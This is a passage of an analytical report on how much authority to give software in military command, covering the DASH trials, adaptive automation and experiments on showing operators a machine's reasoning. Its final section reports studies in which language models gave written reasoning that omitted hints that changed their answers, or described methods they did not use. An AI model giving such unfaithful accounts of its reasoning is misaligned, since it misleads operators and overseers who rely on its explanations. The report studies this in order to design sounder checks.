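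This argument is strongest for tasks in which a person has time to do something useful. If a missile will hit a ship in 10 seconds and a human check takes 40, reducing the machine's authority does not improve the crew's decision and may prevent them from making one in time.

Cummings and colleagues also write that too little automation leads to overloaded memory, biased judgement, inconsistent decisions and boredom. In one simulation they cite, operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16, whether the pace of work was fast or slow. These operators gave only high-level instructions and did no manual steering, so even operators who only supervise can be given too many missiles.

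Preliminary work with military personnel on another Tomahawk task, matching missiles to missions, shows how awkward the compromise can be. One display listed detailed data on both and let the user filter it. The other showed the problem graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the options. Users generally agreed that the detailed display was too much work, but felt that the graphical one left out information they needed to understand the problem fully. The detailed display encourages under-reliance because it takes so much effort to use, while the graphical one encourages over-reliance because it is hard to check.

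Cummings and colleagues suggest that the four stages may be too coarse for such problems, and cite a proposal by Miller and Parasuraman to divide each stage into smaller tasks and set a level of authority for each task. A system could then search for missile assignments automatically but let the user decide which missions matter most.

### The US Air Force's case for machine planning

The US Air Force's DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) provide the strongest recent evidence for letting software do more of the planning. They test software for "battle management", which means directing aircraft and other forces during an operation.

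DASH 2, in July 2025, covered the choice of a weapon system for an already identified target. Six company teams and one military team built tools for this task. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without it. After two weeks of development, it was about as accurate as they were. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, but one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

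Offering more options does not by itself leave more of the decision to people. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reviewing 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take a person almost 17 hours. In practice, software would have to rank or filter them first, which crosses the boundary that mattered in the experiment by Rovira and colleagues.

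DASH 3 took place that September, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The task was to draft courses of action, including routes, supporting aircraft, fuel and timing. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, written for the Air Force, Henley reports that the best software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

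If those rates held in real operations, under-reliance, such as refusing to use the software because it sometimes fails, would be a bigger problem than over-reliance. An officer who approved every plan from the best tool would accept 3 bad plans in 100, while people planning alone would produce 52 in 100.

One reason not to apply the figures directly is that the 97% belongs to the best of several tools, while the 48% describes people generally. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most had been trained for air operations, but the tasks also involved other kinds of forces, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. People and software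 received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot much of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the data and rewritten the guidance so that its software could use them.

Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. These caveats weaken the comparison between 97% and 48% but leave the speed advantage largely intact. Stress and unfamiliar problems are also common in war, so including them in the test was not entirely unfair to people.

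#### How users handled the bad plans

The Air Force's published accounts of the 2025 trials give no figures for how often operators accepted invalid plans or rejected valid ones. DASH 2 compared people working alone with people using the software, and Air Force researchers collected data on performance and workload, but the accounts do not break down the results by whether the software's advice was right. The headline figures for DASH 3 compare the software's plans with people's plans and do not measure the quality of the plans that people chose after seeing the software's suggestions.

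Henley reports that operators' trust rose during DASH 3. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that were a good foundation to build on. Nguyen's account suggests that operators were revising plans rather than accepting them whole, which is encouraging. But their trust could have risen whether or not they noticed the flaws, and the experiment by Rovira and colleagues suggests that rare flaws are the easiest to miss.

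The missing data matter because a few wrong rejections could cancel the benefit of human review. Suppose an officer reviews 100 of the best tool's plans, 97 of them viable, and replaces each rejected plan with one made by people, which has a 48% chance of being viable. Catching two of the three bad plans gains about one viable plan on average, while wrongly rejecting a good plan loses about half a viable plan. Two wrong rejections would therefore cancel the gain, if every bad plan does the same amount of harm.

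The result changes if the officer can replace a rejected plan with another from the software. If that plan also has a 97% chance of being viable, wrongly rejecting the first one does little harm, so the officer can be more suspicious. This is a good reason to have the software prepare several distinct plans. The benefit disappears if they all rely on the same faulty map or outdated record, because the replacement will then be as bad as the original.

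DefenseScoop reports that a wargame in May this year showed that AI tools can significantly improve the Air Force's command and control. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later trial of joint battle management by the Air Force and Space Force. The most useful addition to such trials would be a set of deliberately flawed plans, with a record of what operators did with each one.

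### Which allocation suits which task

Which steps should need human approval depends on how reliable the software is in the conditions at hand, how long a meaningful check takes, and which mistake would be worse.

| Allocation | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| The machine organises information and a person decides | People can judge the evidence well, there is time to do so, and a wrong action would be grave or irreversible |
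| The machine recommends and a person must approve | The software is at least as good as its users, they have independent evidence to check it against, and waiting does less harm than a wrong action |
| The machine acts unless a person vetoes | Waiting for approval would often be fatal, the machine's choice is likely enough to be right to pass the threshold, and the window is long enough for a real check |
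| The machine acts without waiting for a person | No useful check fits in the time available, false engagements are rare or cheap, and commanders can confine the system to a suitable area and type of target |

One system can need several of these allocations at once. A crew might let its software engage ballistic missiles automatically, because little else in the sky moves like one, but require approval for any track that could be an aircraft. That division works only if the software can tell the two apart. A rule that gave Patriot more authority over anti-radiation missiles would also have applied to the Tornado it misclassified as one in 2003. Uncertainty about a target's identity therefore has to weigh against automatic fire, whatever type of target the software reports.

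The case for management by exception or full automation is much weaker for buildings on a target list, like those in Minab and Gaza, because a delay usually does little harm. If commanders want hundreds of strikes a day, the shortage of time results largely from their own choice. They can relieve it by adding reviewers or approving fewer targets, without giving the machine more authority.

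## Moving tasks between operator and machine during a mission

A division of work between operator and machine that suits a missile raid can be dangerous an hour later, when most of the aircraft on the screen are harmless. One remedy is to change the division during the mission. In adaptive automation, the machine changes its own share of the work by a rule designers set in advance, while in adaptable automation the operator decides when to change it.

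Either kind could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, by giving work back to operators who have stopped checking the machine and taking it from those too busy to ask for help. The evidence that it can lighten operators' workload is fairly good, but there is much less evidence that it leads them to follow the machine when they should.

### The control loop

*Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski, 2009) compares adaptive automation to an aircraft's fuel controller, which keeps adjusting the fuel flow to hold the same speed as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. Adaptive automation measures something about the operator or the situation, compares it with a threshold, and moves tasks between operator and machine until the operator's workload is back in a comfortable range. Too little work is also a problem, because the operator's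 attention slips.

Designers can choose among several signals, each with a weakness:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mission events | A hostile missile crosses a set range and nobody has engaged it | Takes no account of how busy the operator is |
| Performance | The operator responds slowly or misses changes on the map | Can take minutes to reveal a problem |
| Physiology | Pupil size or heart rate changes | Lags behind the work, and can look the same whether a hard-working operator is coping or failing |
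| A model of the operator | Many ambiguous tracks are on the screen | Assumes that everyone finds the same situation equally hard |

Hybrid systems combine several signals to compensate for these weaknesses.

The machine can take over a whole task, such as identifying targets, or only some of the objects in it, such as obvious airliners. The rule for handing work to the machine also has to state when the operator gets it back. Suppose the software starts labelling routine tracks when there are more than 25 on the screen. If it returns them to the operator as soon as the number drops to 25, one aircraft flying in and out of radar range could move the work back and forth several times a minute. A lower threshold for returning the tracks, such as 15, prevents this.

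### Letting the operator decide

According to *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, a machine that switches by itself is harder to predict, but leaving the switching to the operator adds to the operator's work. De Greef and Arciszewski add that an overloaded operator will probably neglect to switch. Adaptable automation, which depends on the operator to switch, can therefore lead to under-reliance when help would be most useful.

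Delegation interfaces are meant to make it easier for operators to ask for help. They are often called playbooks because the operator calls a named plan, as a sports team calls a play. An operator might choose "search this sector with two drones" and set a no-fly area and a fuel reserve, and the software then works out routes and timing. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite preliminary evidence from 2005 that delegation helps people supervise several uncrewed vehicles, but they say researchers still need to show that it works under heavy workload and stress.

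Operators can also make some of these decisions before the mission. In *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009) propose "working agreements", in which users set upper and lower limits on automation and the machine adjusts its level only within them. A crew could, for example, let the software label airliners by itself but never label an aircraft hostile. Another compromise is for the software to ask before moving a task, as it did in the study of Army aviators by Ranes and colleagues.

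### The Army-funded experiments

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested adaptive automation in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. Participants supervised an uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle. They identified targets that the aircraft found, rerouted the ground vehicle around obstacles and answered radio calls. They also watched a map for icons that moved, which tested change detection.

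A first experiment tested 16 young adults without automation. They noticed 35% of the moves that happened while they were working with the aircraft, but only 13% of those that happened while the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing.

A second group of 16 then flew missions under three conditions. In the manual condition, they had no aid. In the static condition, target-recognition software took over identifying the aircraft's targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over at the same point only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the four moves so far. The first two rows below cover the second half of the missions.

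| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Participants' own workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Participants did much better with either kind of automation than with none. They also noticed more changes and had a lower workload with adaptive automation than with static automation, but the difference in situation awareness between the two was not statistically significant.

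The advantage of adaptive over static automation is hard to explain, because participants received almost the same help in both. Nearly everyone fell below the threshold, so the software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment as in the static missions, and stayed on until the end. Parasuraman and colleagues credit the adaptive rule's sensitivity to individual differences, but the rule withheld the software in only four missions. The experiment is good evidence that automating one task frees attention for others, but weak evidence for adjusting the timing of automation to each person.

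It also leaves over-reliance untested. The researchers did not analyse target identification after the software took it over, so the results cannot show whether participants would have caught the software's mistakes. An adaptive system also has to return tasks as well as take them over, but this software never returned target identification to the operator during a mission.

### The Dutch naval work

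De Greef, Arciszewski and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO designed adaptive automation for a combat management system, the software that a warship's command team uses to identify and engage tracks. The operator and the machine each keep their own assessment of every track, and the software compares the two. The machine's authority has four levels:

| Level | What the machine does |
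|---|---|
| Advice | Keeps an assessment that the operator can look up |
| Consent | Also alerts the operator when the two assessments differ |
| Veto | Acts on its own assessment and tells the operator, who can intervene |
| System | Takes over the task entirely |

("Consent" means something weaker here than in management by consent.)

The system provides two kinds of help. "Global aiding" relieves an overloaded operator by taking over the work that contributes least to their understanding of the situation. "Local aiding" helps with a single track that the operator has missed or put off. For example, it might step in if nobody had identified track 27, the aircraft approaching an air base, by the time it was 40 kilometres away.

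Four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy tried the system in simulated missions of about 20 minutes. De Greef and Arciszewski report that performance clearly improved in the adaptive mode, while reported workload and trust did not change. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010) also describes an evaluation with eight naval officers. It reports a 60% gain in efficiency, rising to 65% in the more complicated scenarios, and no negative side effects.

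The participants were experienced operators using realistic equipment, so the result is more relevant to a warship than a result from students would be. But efficiency can rise just because software processes tracks faster than people do, so a 60% gain does not show that the officers caught the software's wrong labels. With only eight participants, the trial could also easily have missed rare but serious failures.

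### How switching could reduce each error

Handing tasks back to operators could counter over-reliance by keeping them in practice at checking the automation. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants take over an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes. Once the automation resumed, the participants caught significantly more of its failures. An air-defence crew could practise similarly in quiet periods by identifying every tenth routine track before seeing the software's label.

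Moving tasks to the machine could counter under-reliance by making sure that operators get help when they are busy. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a study by Hilburn and colleagues in which military air traffic controllers used software that advised on descent paths. Pupil and heart rate measurements indicated a lower workload when the software came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. These measurements cannot show whether the controllers followed bad advice or rejected good advice.

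### Where switching goes wrong

#### Misreading the operator

In the Dutch trial's missions without adaptive help, those about smuggling contained more ambiguous tracks than those about conventional warfare. The naval personnel left more tracks waiting for a first look and responded more slowly in the smuggling missions, but rated their workload no higher. De Greef and Arciszewski think the personnel kept their work comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of leaving other contacts unidentified. One participant admitted that his workload rating should have been at the maximum much of the time. A trigger based on these ratings would have withheld help while unidentified tracks accumulated.

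Performance can also be a misleading sign of overload. The warfare officers left more alerts outstanding than their assistants did, apparently because they had been trained to concentrate on the difficult cases. A rule that counted outstanding alerts could have wrongly classified the officers as overloaded.

Small samples add to the problem. In the Army-funded experiment, participants got help if they noticed fewer than two of four map changes. If noticing each change is independent of noticing the others, someone who normally notices 60% of changes has about an 18% chance of getting unneeded help, and someone who normally notices only 30% has about a 35% chance of getting no help.

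A more serious flaw is that the Dutch design treats a growing number of disagreements between operator and machine as a sign of overload. Disagreements can increase because the operator's picture is out of date, but also because the operator is correctly rejecting bad labels. Suppose software keeps mistaking returning friendly jets for missiles, as Patriot did with a British Tornado in 2003, and an alert crew overrules it five times in ten minutes. A trigger based on disagreement alone could then hand the labelling to the software that is getting it wrong. De Greef and Arciszewski also use response times and the number and type of tracks, which reduces the danger. Barring the machine from gaining authority over any track whose label is in dispute would reduce it further.

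#### Mode confusion and bad timing

Switching can itself add to an operator's workload, even when the trigger is right. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, ran three studies of 40 people each, using a NASA simulation in which participants do several jobs at once. Pupil size and participants' ratings suggested that moving a tracking task between manual and automatic control raised workload for up to 30 seconds.

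Some participants also lost track of whether they or the automation was doing the task. In the second study, six misread the mode and so got no relief from the automation. Rowan improved the instructions, but in the third study 15 of the 40 participants still did not immediately notice when tracking was automatic. The third study switched modes at fixed times, so it tested the effects of switching but not how well a trigger times the switch. Performance scores did not measurably change around the switches, though the simulation averaged them over five seconds, which may have hidden brief lapses.

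Confusion about a missile battery's mode can be fatal, as it was in 2003 when a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. A system that changes modes by itself would give crews more chances to make this kind of mistake.

An adaptive rule also tends to move tasks at a bad moment, because overload triggers it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo estimate that performance measures can take tens of seconds to many minutes to register a problem. If detection takes 60 seconds and the operator needs another 30 to adjust, the help arrives too late for a crew with about a minute to decide, like the one that shot down the Tornado.

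Designers have tried to deal with this in at least two ways. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-Robot Teams* (Giele, Mioch and colleagues, 2015) uses an allocation rule that accounts for both the operator's workload and the burden of switching tasks. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an assistant designed to predict overload in military helicopter crews who also direct drones from the cockpit. It simulates upcoming tasks and estimates their demands on the crew's sight, hearing, thinking, hands and speech.

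The assistant starts with the smallest useful intervention. If the crew has neglected a task but has time for it, the assistant points the task out. If the crew is overloaded, it simplifies the work, for example by offering a solution that takes one button press. It takes over only if the crew cannot cope and the risk is high. This leaves as much of the work as possible with the crew, who are then less likely to lose track of the situation. Brand and Schulte tested the assistant in a simulator with trained military pilots. The assistant cannot predict surprises such as a sudden threat to a drone, so it has to react to them after they happen.

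### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several recent proposals would give machines more flexible authority, but the evidence for them comes from computer simulations, small expert reviews and written scenarios, not from trials with operators carrying out missions.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate "dynamic autonomy calibration". In their model, the machine's authority $U$ changes at the rate

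$$\dot U = k_1T + k_2S - k_3\sigma,$$

where $T$ is the operator's calibrated trust, $S$ is how far operator and machine share the same picture, and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the environment. The example is an hour spent planning a cyberattack on air defences that could also cut off civilian services. With the published settings, $k_1 = 0.45$, $k_2 = 0.35$, $k_3 = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.35$, the machine gains authority whenever $0.45T + 0.35S$ is above about 0.09. It starts at 0.27, so authority rises even though uncertainty is high, and by this formula it falls only once trust and shared awareness are very low.

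In the simulation, trust collapsed faster than the oversight process could reduce the machine's autonomy, and the machine lost its authority abruptly. A real operator would have to take back the work with little warning, which a good rule should avoid. The plan met the model's test of proportionality, which weighs military advantage against civilian harm, for only 44% of the hour.

When the operator is overloaded, the model also reduces the machine's authority and slows the arrival of new tasks. The Dutch naval system instead gives the machine more work. Delaying tasks is sensible for a planned strike that can wait, but a ship cannot delay incoming missiles. Tying authority to trust is also risky, because an operator who trusts the machine too much would give it more authority. Maathuis and Cools use "trust" to mean calibrated trust, which a real system could establish only by comparing the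 operator's trust with the machine's record.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) varies the machine's authority by type of action. In its mixed design for a fleet of uncrewed naval vessels, software gathers and interprets most of the information and carries out routine manoeuvres. Safety-critical actions need human approval, and commanders can lock a task to that mode so that nobody can switch it during the mission. Two naval experts reviewed the original designs and two others reviewed the mixed one. The paper lists mode confusion and over-reliance among the mixed design's drawbacks.

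In the paper's worked example, the "human-approved" mode undermines the lock because it also lets the system act when a visible countdown runs out. That is management by exception, so a lock meant to guarantee human approval should leave out the countdown.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposal on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why while leaving them to work out how. A commander would give an autonomous system a purpose, limits and an acceptable level of risk, and the system would act within them without seeking approval for each step. The best argument for this is that an enemy can jam the radio link that continuous human control depends on, and a machine that must wait for approval is then of little use.

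The comparison with human subordinates is weaker. Mission command depends on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues list as not applicable to machines, though they think a commander can develop confidence in how a machine behaves. They also say that whether a machine can follow a commander's intent depends on the context. A lieutenant sent to destroy a barracks who finds a playground there will probably call off the attack, knowing the commander would want that. A machine may call it off only if someone anticipated the playground. Mission command therefore requires commanders to decide largely before launch how much to rely on a machine, and a commander who has overestimated it may be unable to correct the mistake once the link is lost.

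## Showing operators the machine's reasoning

Anyone who has to approve a machine's recommendation needs some way to judge it. Interface designers usually try to provide this through transparency, which means showing what the machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. In experiments, transparency often helps operators accept good advice, but it is much less reliable at helping them reject bad advice, which is usually the main reason for wanting transparency.

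### Three levels of transparency

Military studies commonly use the model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, which Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014) wrote for the US Army Research Laboratory. Each level of transparency in the model supports one step in a standard account of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives what is there, then understands what it means, then projects what will happen next.

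Suppose the software recommends sending drone 2 instead of boat 1 to search a harbour mouth. The three levels might look like this:

| Level | What the display shows | A mistake this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current action | "Goal: search the harbour mouth by 14:00. Plan: drone 2 leaves now by the northern route." | The commander has since moved the search to the southern pier |
| 2. Reasons | "Staying undetected counts for 60%, speed for 30% and fuel for 10%. Drone 2 is harder to detect and takes 12 minutes, against 25 for boat 1. Rain slows the boat. Nothing affects the drone." | The map shows an enemy radar on the drone's route |
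| 3. Projected outcome | "Drone 2 will arrive at 13:40 and finish by 13:55 with 15% of its fuel left. The wind report is three hours old, so fuel use is uncertain." | The flight home takes 20% of the drone's fuel |

A level 3 display normally also includes levels 1 and 2. In each row, the operator finds the mistake by comparing the display with an order, a map or a fuel table. Without something to compare it with, the operator can judge only whether the reasoning sounds sensible.

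### Mixed results from the first experiments

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested three levels of transparency in software that helped participants direct several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For every mission, the software proposed a best plan and a second choice. Participants completed eight missions at each level, and the software was wrong in three of every eight. Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not.

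That experiment supported IMPACT, a Pentagon research programme on helping one operator manage many uncrewed vehicles. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites related work by Stowers and colleagues, which also found that operators used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. The paper adds that telling operators about uncertainty in the environment, such as the unknown effect of fog on a vehicle's speed, can help them accept correct advice.

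The conditions in the 2016 experiment favoured transparency, though. Participants saw mistakes often, and the mistakes involved outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, that they could compare with the plan. An operator who has seen 200 good plans in a row may check the next one less closely.

Other experiments found less benefit. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated ground robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. One group saw only the robot's current status, a second also saw its reasons, and a third saw its projections as well. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness, and trust rose during the experiment only in the second group. The report still concludes that such displays could improve situation awareness, but its results give little support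 for that.

Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, also measured how much participants checked an automated aid's advice. Participants used the imperfect aid to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission, and could verify its advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. More transparency did not make their decisions more accurate, but they checked less.

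Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because participants saved effort without a measurable loss of accuracy. That is reasonable when the display and the calculator use the same correct data. In a command post, however, an independent check can also reveal that the data are wrong. A clear display of the machine's reasoning about an outdated record would not reveal this, so less checking could lead to harmful mistakes.

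### Better judgement or more agreement

The machine's reasons can help an operator spot a mistake, or they can make the operator more inclined to agree whatever the quality of the advice. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell a signal from noise, separates these effects. *Sensitivity* is how well the operator tells right advice from wrong, and *bias* is the operator's general readiness to accept or reject it.

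Let $H$ be the share of right recommendations the operator accepts and $F$ the share of wrong ones. The usual measures are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and grows as the two rates move apart. Bias, $c$, is negative for someone who tends to agree.

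Suppose an operator sees 100 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones on an old display, and then on three possible replacements:

| Display | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 80 | 40 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Replacement A | 90 | 57 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Replacement B | 90 | 24 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Replacement C | 90 | 40 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

All three replacements raise the operator's acceptance of right advice to 90%. Replacement A only makes the operator more willing to agree. Replacement B improves the operator's judgement without changing their general willingness to agree. Replacement C somewhat improves the operator's judgement and makes them somewhat more willing to agree, and they accept as much wrong advice as before.

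Replacement A can look like a success when measured by overall accuracy, even though the operator judges the advice no better than with the old display. If the software is right 80% of the time, the operator makes 76 correct decisions in 100 with the old display and about 81 with replacement A.

#### What the Australian experiments show

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have reported both measures in a series of experiments. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest version of the task. Participants choose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover them. An aid recommends one vehicle and is right 80% of the time. When it is wrong, it has left out a factor such as rain on the route, or miscalculated its effect.

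The low-transparency display shows how much weight the aid gave each factor. The high-transparency display also shows which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor and includes bar graphs of its calculations. If the aid left the rain out of its calculations, the rain symbol appears on the map but not in the graph, so an attentive participant can find the mistake.

Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their team's experiments and found that high transparency improved sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered reported workload and raised trust. It also increased the bias towards agreeing with the advice. People accepted more of the right advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice, which is the pattern of replacement C. This result is useful to an air force that wants its planners to use good software more, but it offers little to a crew whose main danger is shooting down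 a friendly aircraft.

The pooled average also hides the fact that similar displays on similar tasks have improved people's judgement in some experiments and worsened it in others. In an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe, participants given more transparent displays rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at telling it from correct advice.

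The aid's reliability may explain part of this. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024), participants learned before each set of missions how reliable the aid would be. With the less reliable aid, high transparency helped them reject wrong advice and made them less likely to reject correct advice. With the more reliable aid, it did not stop them from accepting wrong advice. The researchers suspect that participants did not study the aid's reasons closely when they expected it to be right. If so, transparency does less to prevent over-reliance on highly reliable software, which is the kind armed forces most want to buy.

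### How much reasoning to show

Adding detail can also undo the benefit of showing operators the machine's reasons. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, 60 participants guided a simulated convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles while watching for threats on camera. Software called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, of which 12 were right and 6 were wrong. A commander sent messages saying whether a hazard on the current route was real or had cleared, so participants could spot the wrong suggestions.

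One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the reason and how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the information.

| | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
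| Sensitivity | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Bias | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

(The sensitivity and bias rows are rough calculations from the group averages. Wright and colleagues did not report them for this task.)

Giving operators a short reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds, with no significant rise in wrong rejections. Operators became better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones and less biased towards agreeing, so this is even better than replacement B. The group that relied on RoboLeader most appropriately also gave it the lowest trust rating, so a manager who chose between the displays by trust questionnaire would have picked the wrong one. Only the difference in trust from the third group was statistically significant.

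These reasons made people less likely to accept the machine's recommendations, while the Australian displays made them more likely to. The difference may be due to what participants could see without the added information. In the convoy task, they knew only that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original, so accepting it was an easy default. The reason gave them a specific hazard to look for in the commander's messages. In the Australian task, the map already showed the relevant facts, and a tidy graph of the aid's calculations could lead people to stop reading the map.

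The third group's result is awkward for designers because operators seem to need to know how old their information is. The error in the Minab school strike began with an outdated record. Wright and colleagues think the time stamps created ambiguity and encouraged complacency. A six-hour-old report may still be true, and an operator can't tell from its age alone what to do about it. It might be more useful to flag a newer report that contradicts the old one, though this experiment did not test that.

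In a second experiment with the same convoy task, the display also marked possible hazards on the alternative route. This time, the reasons had little effect on wrong acceptances, and differences between individuals mattered more. Adding the age of the information still appeared to encourage complacency. The value of a reason therefore depends on what else the operator can see, and a result from one display may not apply to another.

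The simulation also paused while participants made up their minds. Few crews have that luxury.

### Time pressure and choosing the level of detail

Operators need time to read a machine's reasons, and air-defence crews may have less than a minute. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send. Higher transparency made their decisions more accurate, but it did not make up for the accuracy lost under the shorter limit. Designers who use a more transparent display to justify a shorter decision window are therefore likely to reduce accuracy.

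One proposed compromise lets operators ask for detail when they need it. They might study the machine's reasons more closely when they have asked for them, and could skip them in easy cases. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. Each participant worked with low transparency, with high transparency, and in a third condition where they chose between the two on each mission.

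Letting participants choose the level of detail did not improve accuracy over either fixed level. They asked for the detailed display on only 41% of missions, even though there was no penalty for doing so, and 33 of the 161 never asked for it. In the first experiment, participants also reported a higher workload when they had to choose.

In the first experiment, participants asked for detail on missions that they had rated harder (5.5 out of 10, against 3.9 for the others). But they asked for it about as often on low-risk missions (37%) as on high-risk ones (40%), although a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. Calibrated reliance requires extra care when an error would be serious, and letting participants choose when to see detail did not produce it. Officers with lives at stake might choose differently, but we can't tell from an experiment in which a high-risk mistake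 cost students only a few dollars more.

High transparency did not clearly help in these experiments. In the first, it raised the share of correct advice that operators accepted from 88% to 92%, but it also increased their bias towards agreeing and did not change their sensitivity, much like replacement A. In the second, the overall difference in sensitivity just missed statistical significance. Letting operators choose the level of transparency therefore had little room to show a benefit. The results still suggest that designers should not expect operators to find the right level of detail for themselves.

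### Reasons that operators can check

The experiments point to a difference between information that helps an operator check a recommendation and an account that only makes it sound convincing. Suppose the software labels track 27, the unidentified aircraft approaching an air base, as hostile. One display reads "descending, outside the civil corridor, no transponder reply". The operator can check each claim against the altitude record, the airspace map and the radio log. Another display reads "flight behaviour strongly consistent with an attack", which may be true but doesn't give any specific observation the operator can check.

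Visual explanations can be just as uninformative. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which image-recognition software marks the parts of a photograph that influenced its answer. The photograph shows a dog, and the marked areas look almost the same whether the software is explaining its evidence for a Siberian husky or for a flute. An explanation that looks the same for a right answer and a wrong one cannot improve sensitivity and can only change how readily people agree.

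Written explanations can have the same weakness. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that they did not lead people to override wrong advice more often. The explanations that reduced aversion to the AI in *Black Box Warfare* may have had the same problem.

#### Explanations from language models

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any recommendation, and that reason may have little to do with how the model arrived at it. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

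Explanations that a model gives afterwards can be wrong in the same way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. These models are now old, so an armed force would need to repeat such tests on the model it plans to use.

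An old label in a target database can act much like a hint that changes a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Suppose a language model nominates a building mainly because a record calls it a barracks, but justifies the choice by citing nearby vehicles and the unit's history. An officer could confirm every sentence of that justification without learning that the nomination depended on the record.

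An inaccurate account of the model's reasoning can still be useful if it points to real evidence. If the model cites a satellite image from last week, the officer can open the image and look for a playground, whether or not the image influenced the model. The officer mainly needs to know whether the building is a military target. A safer design would therefore link each factual claim to a dated source and show the evidence against the nomination alongside the evidence for it. It would treat the model's account of its own reasoning as much weaker evidence.

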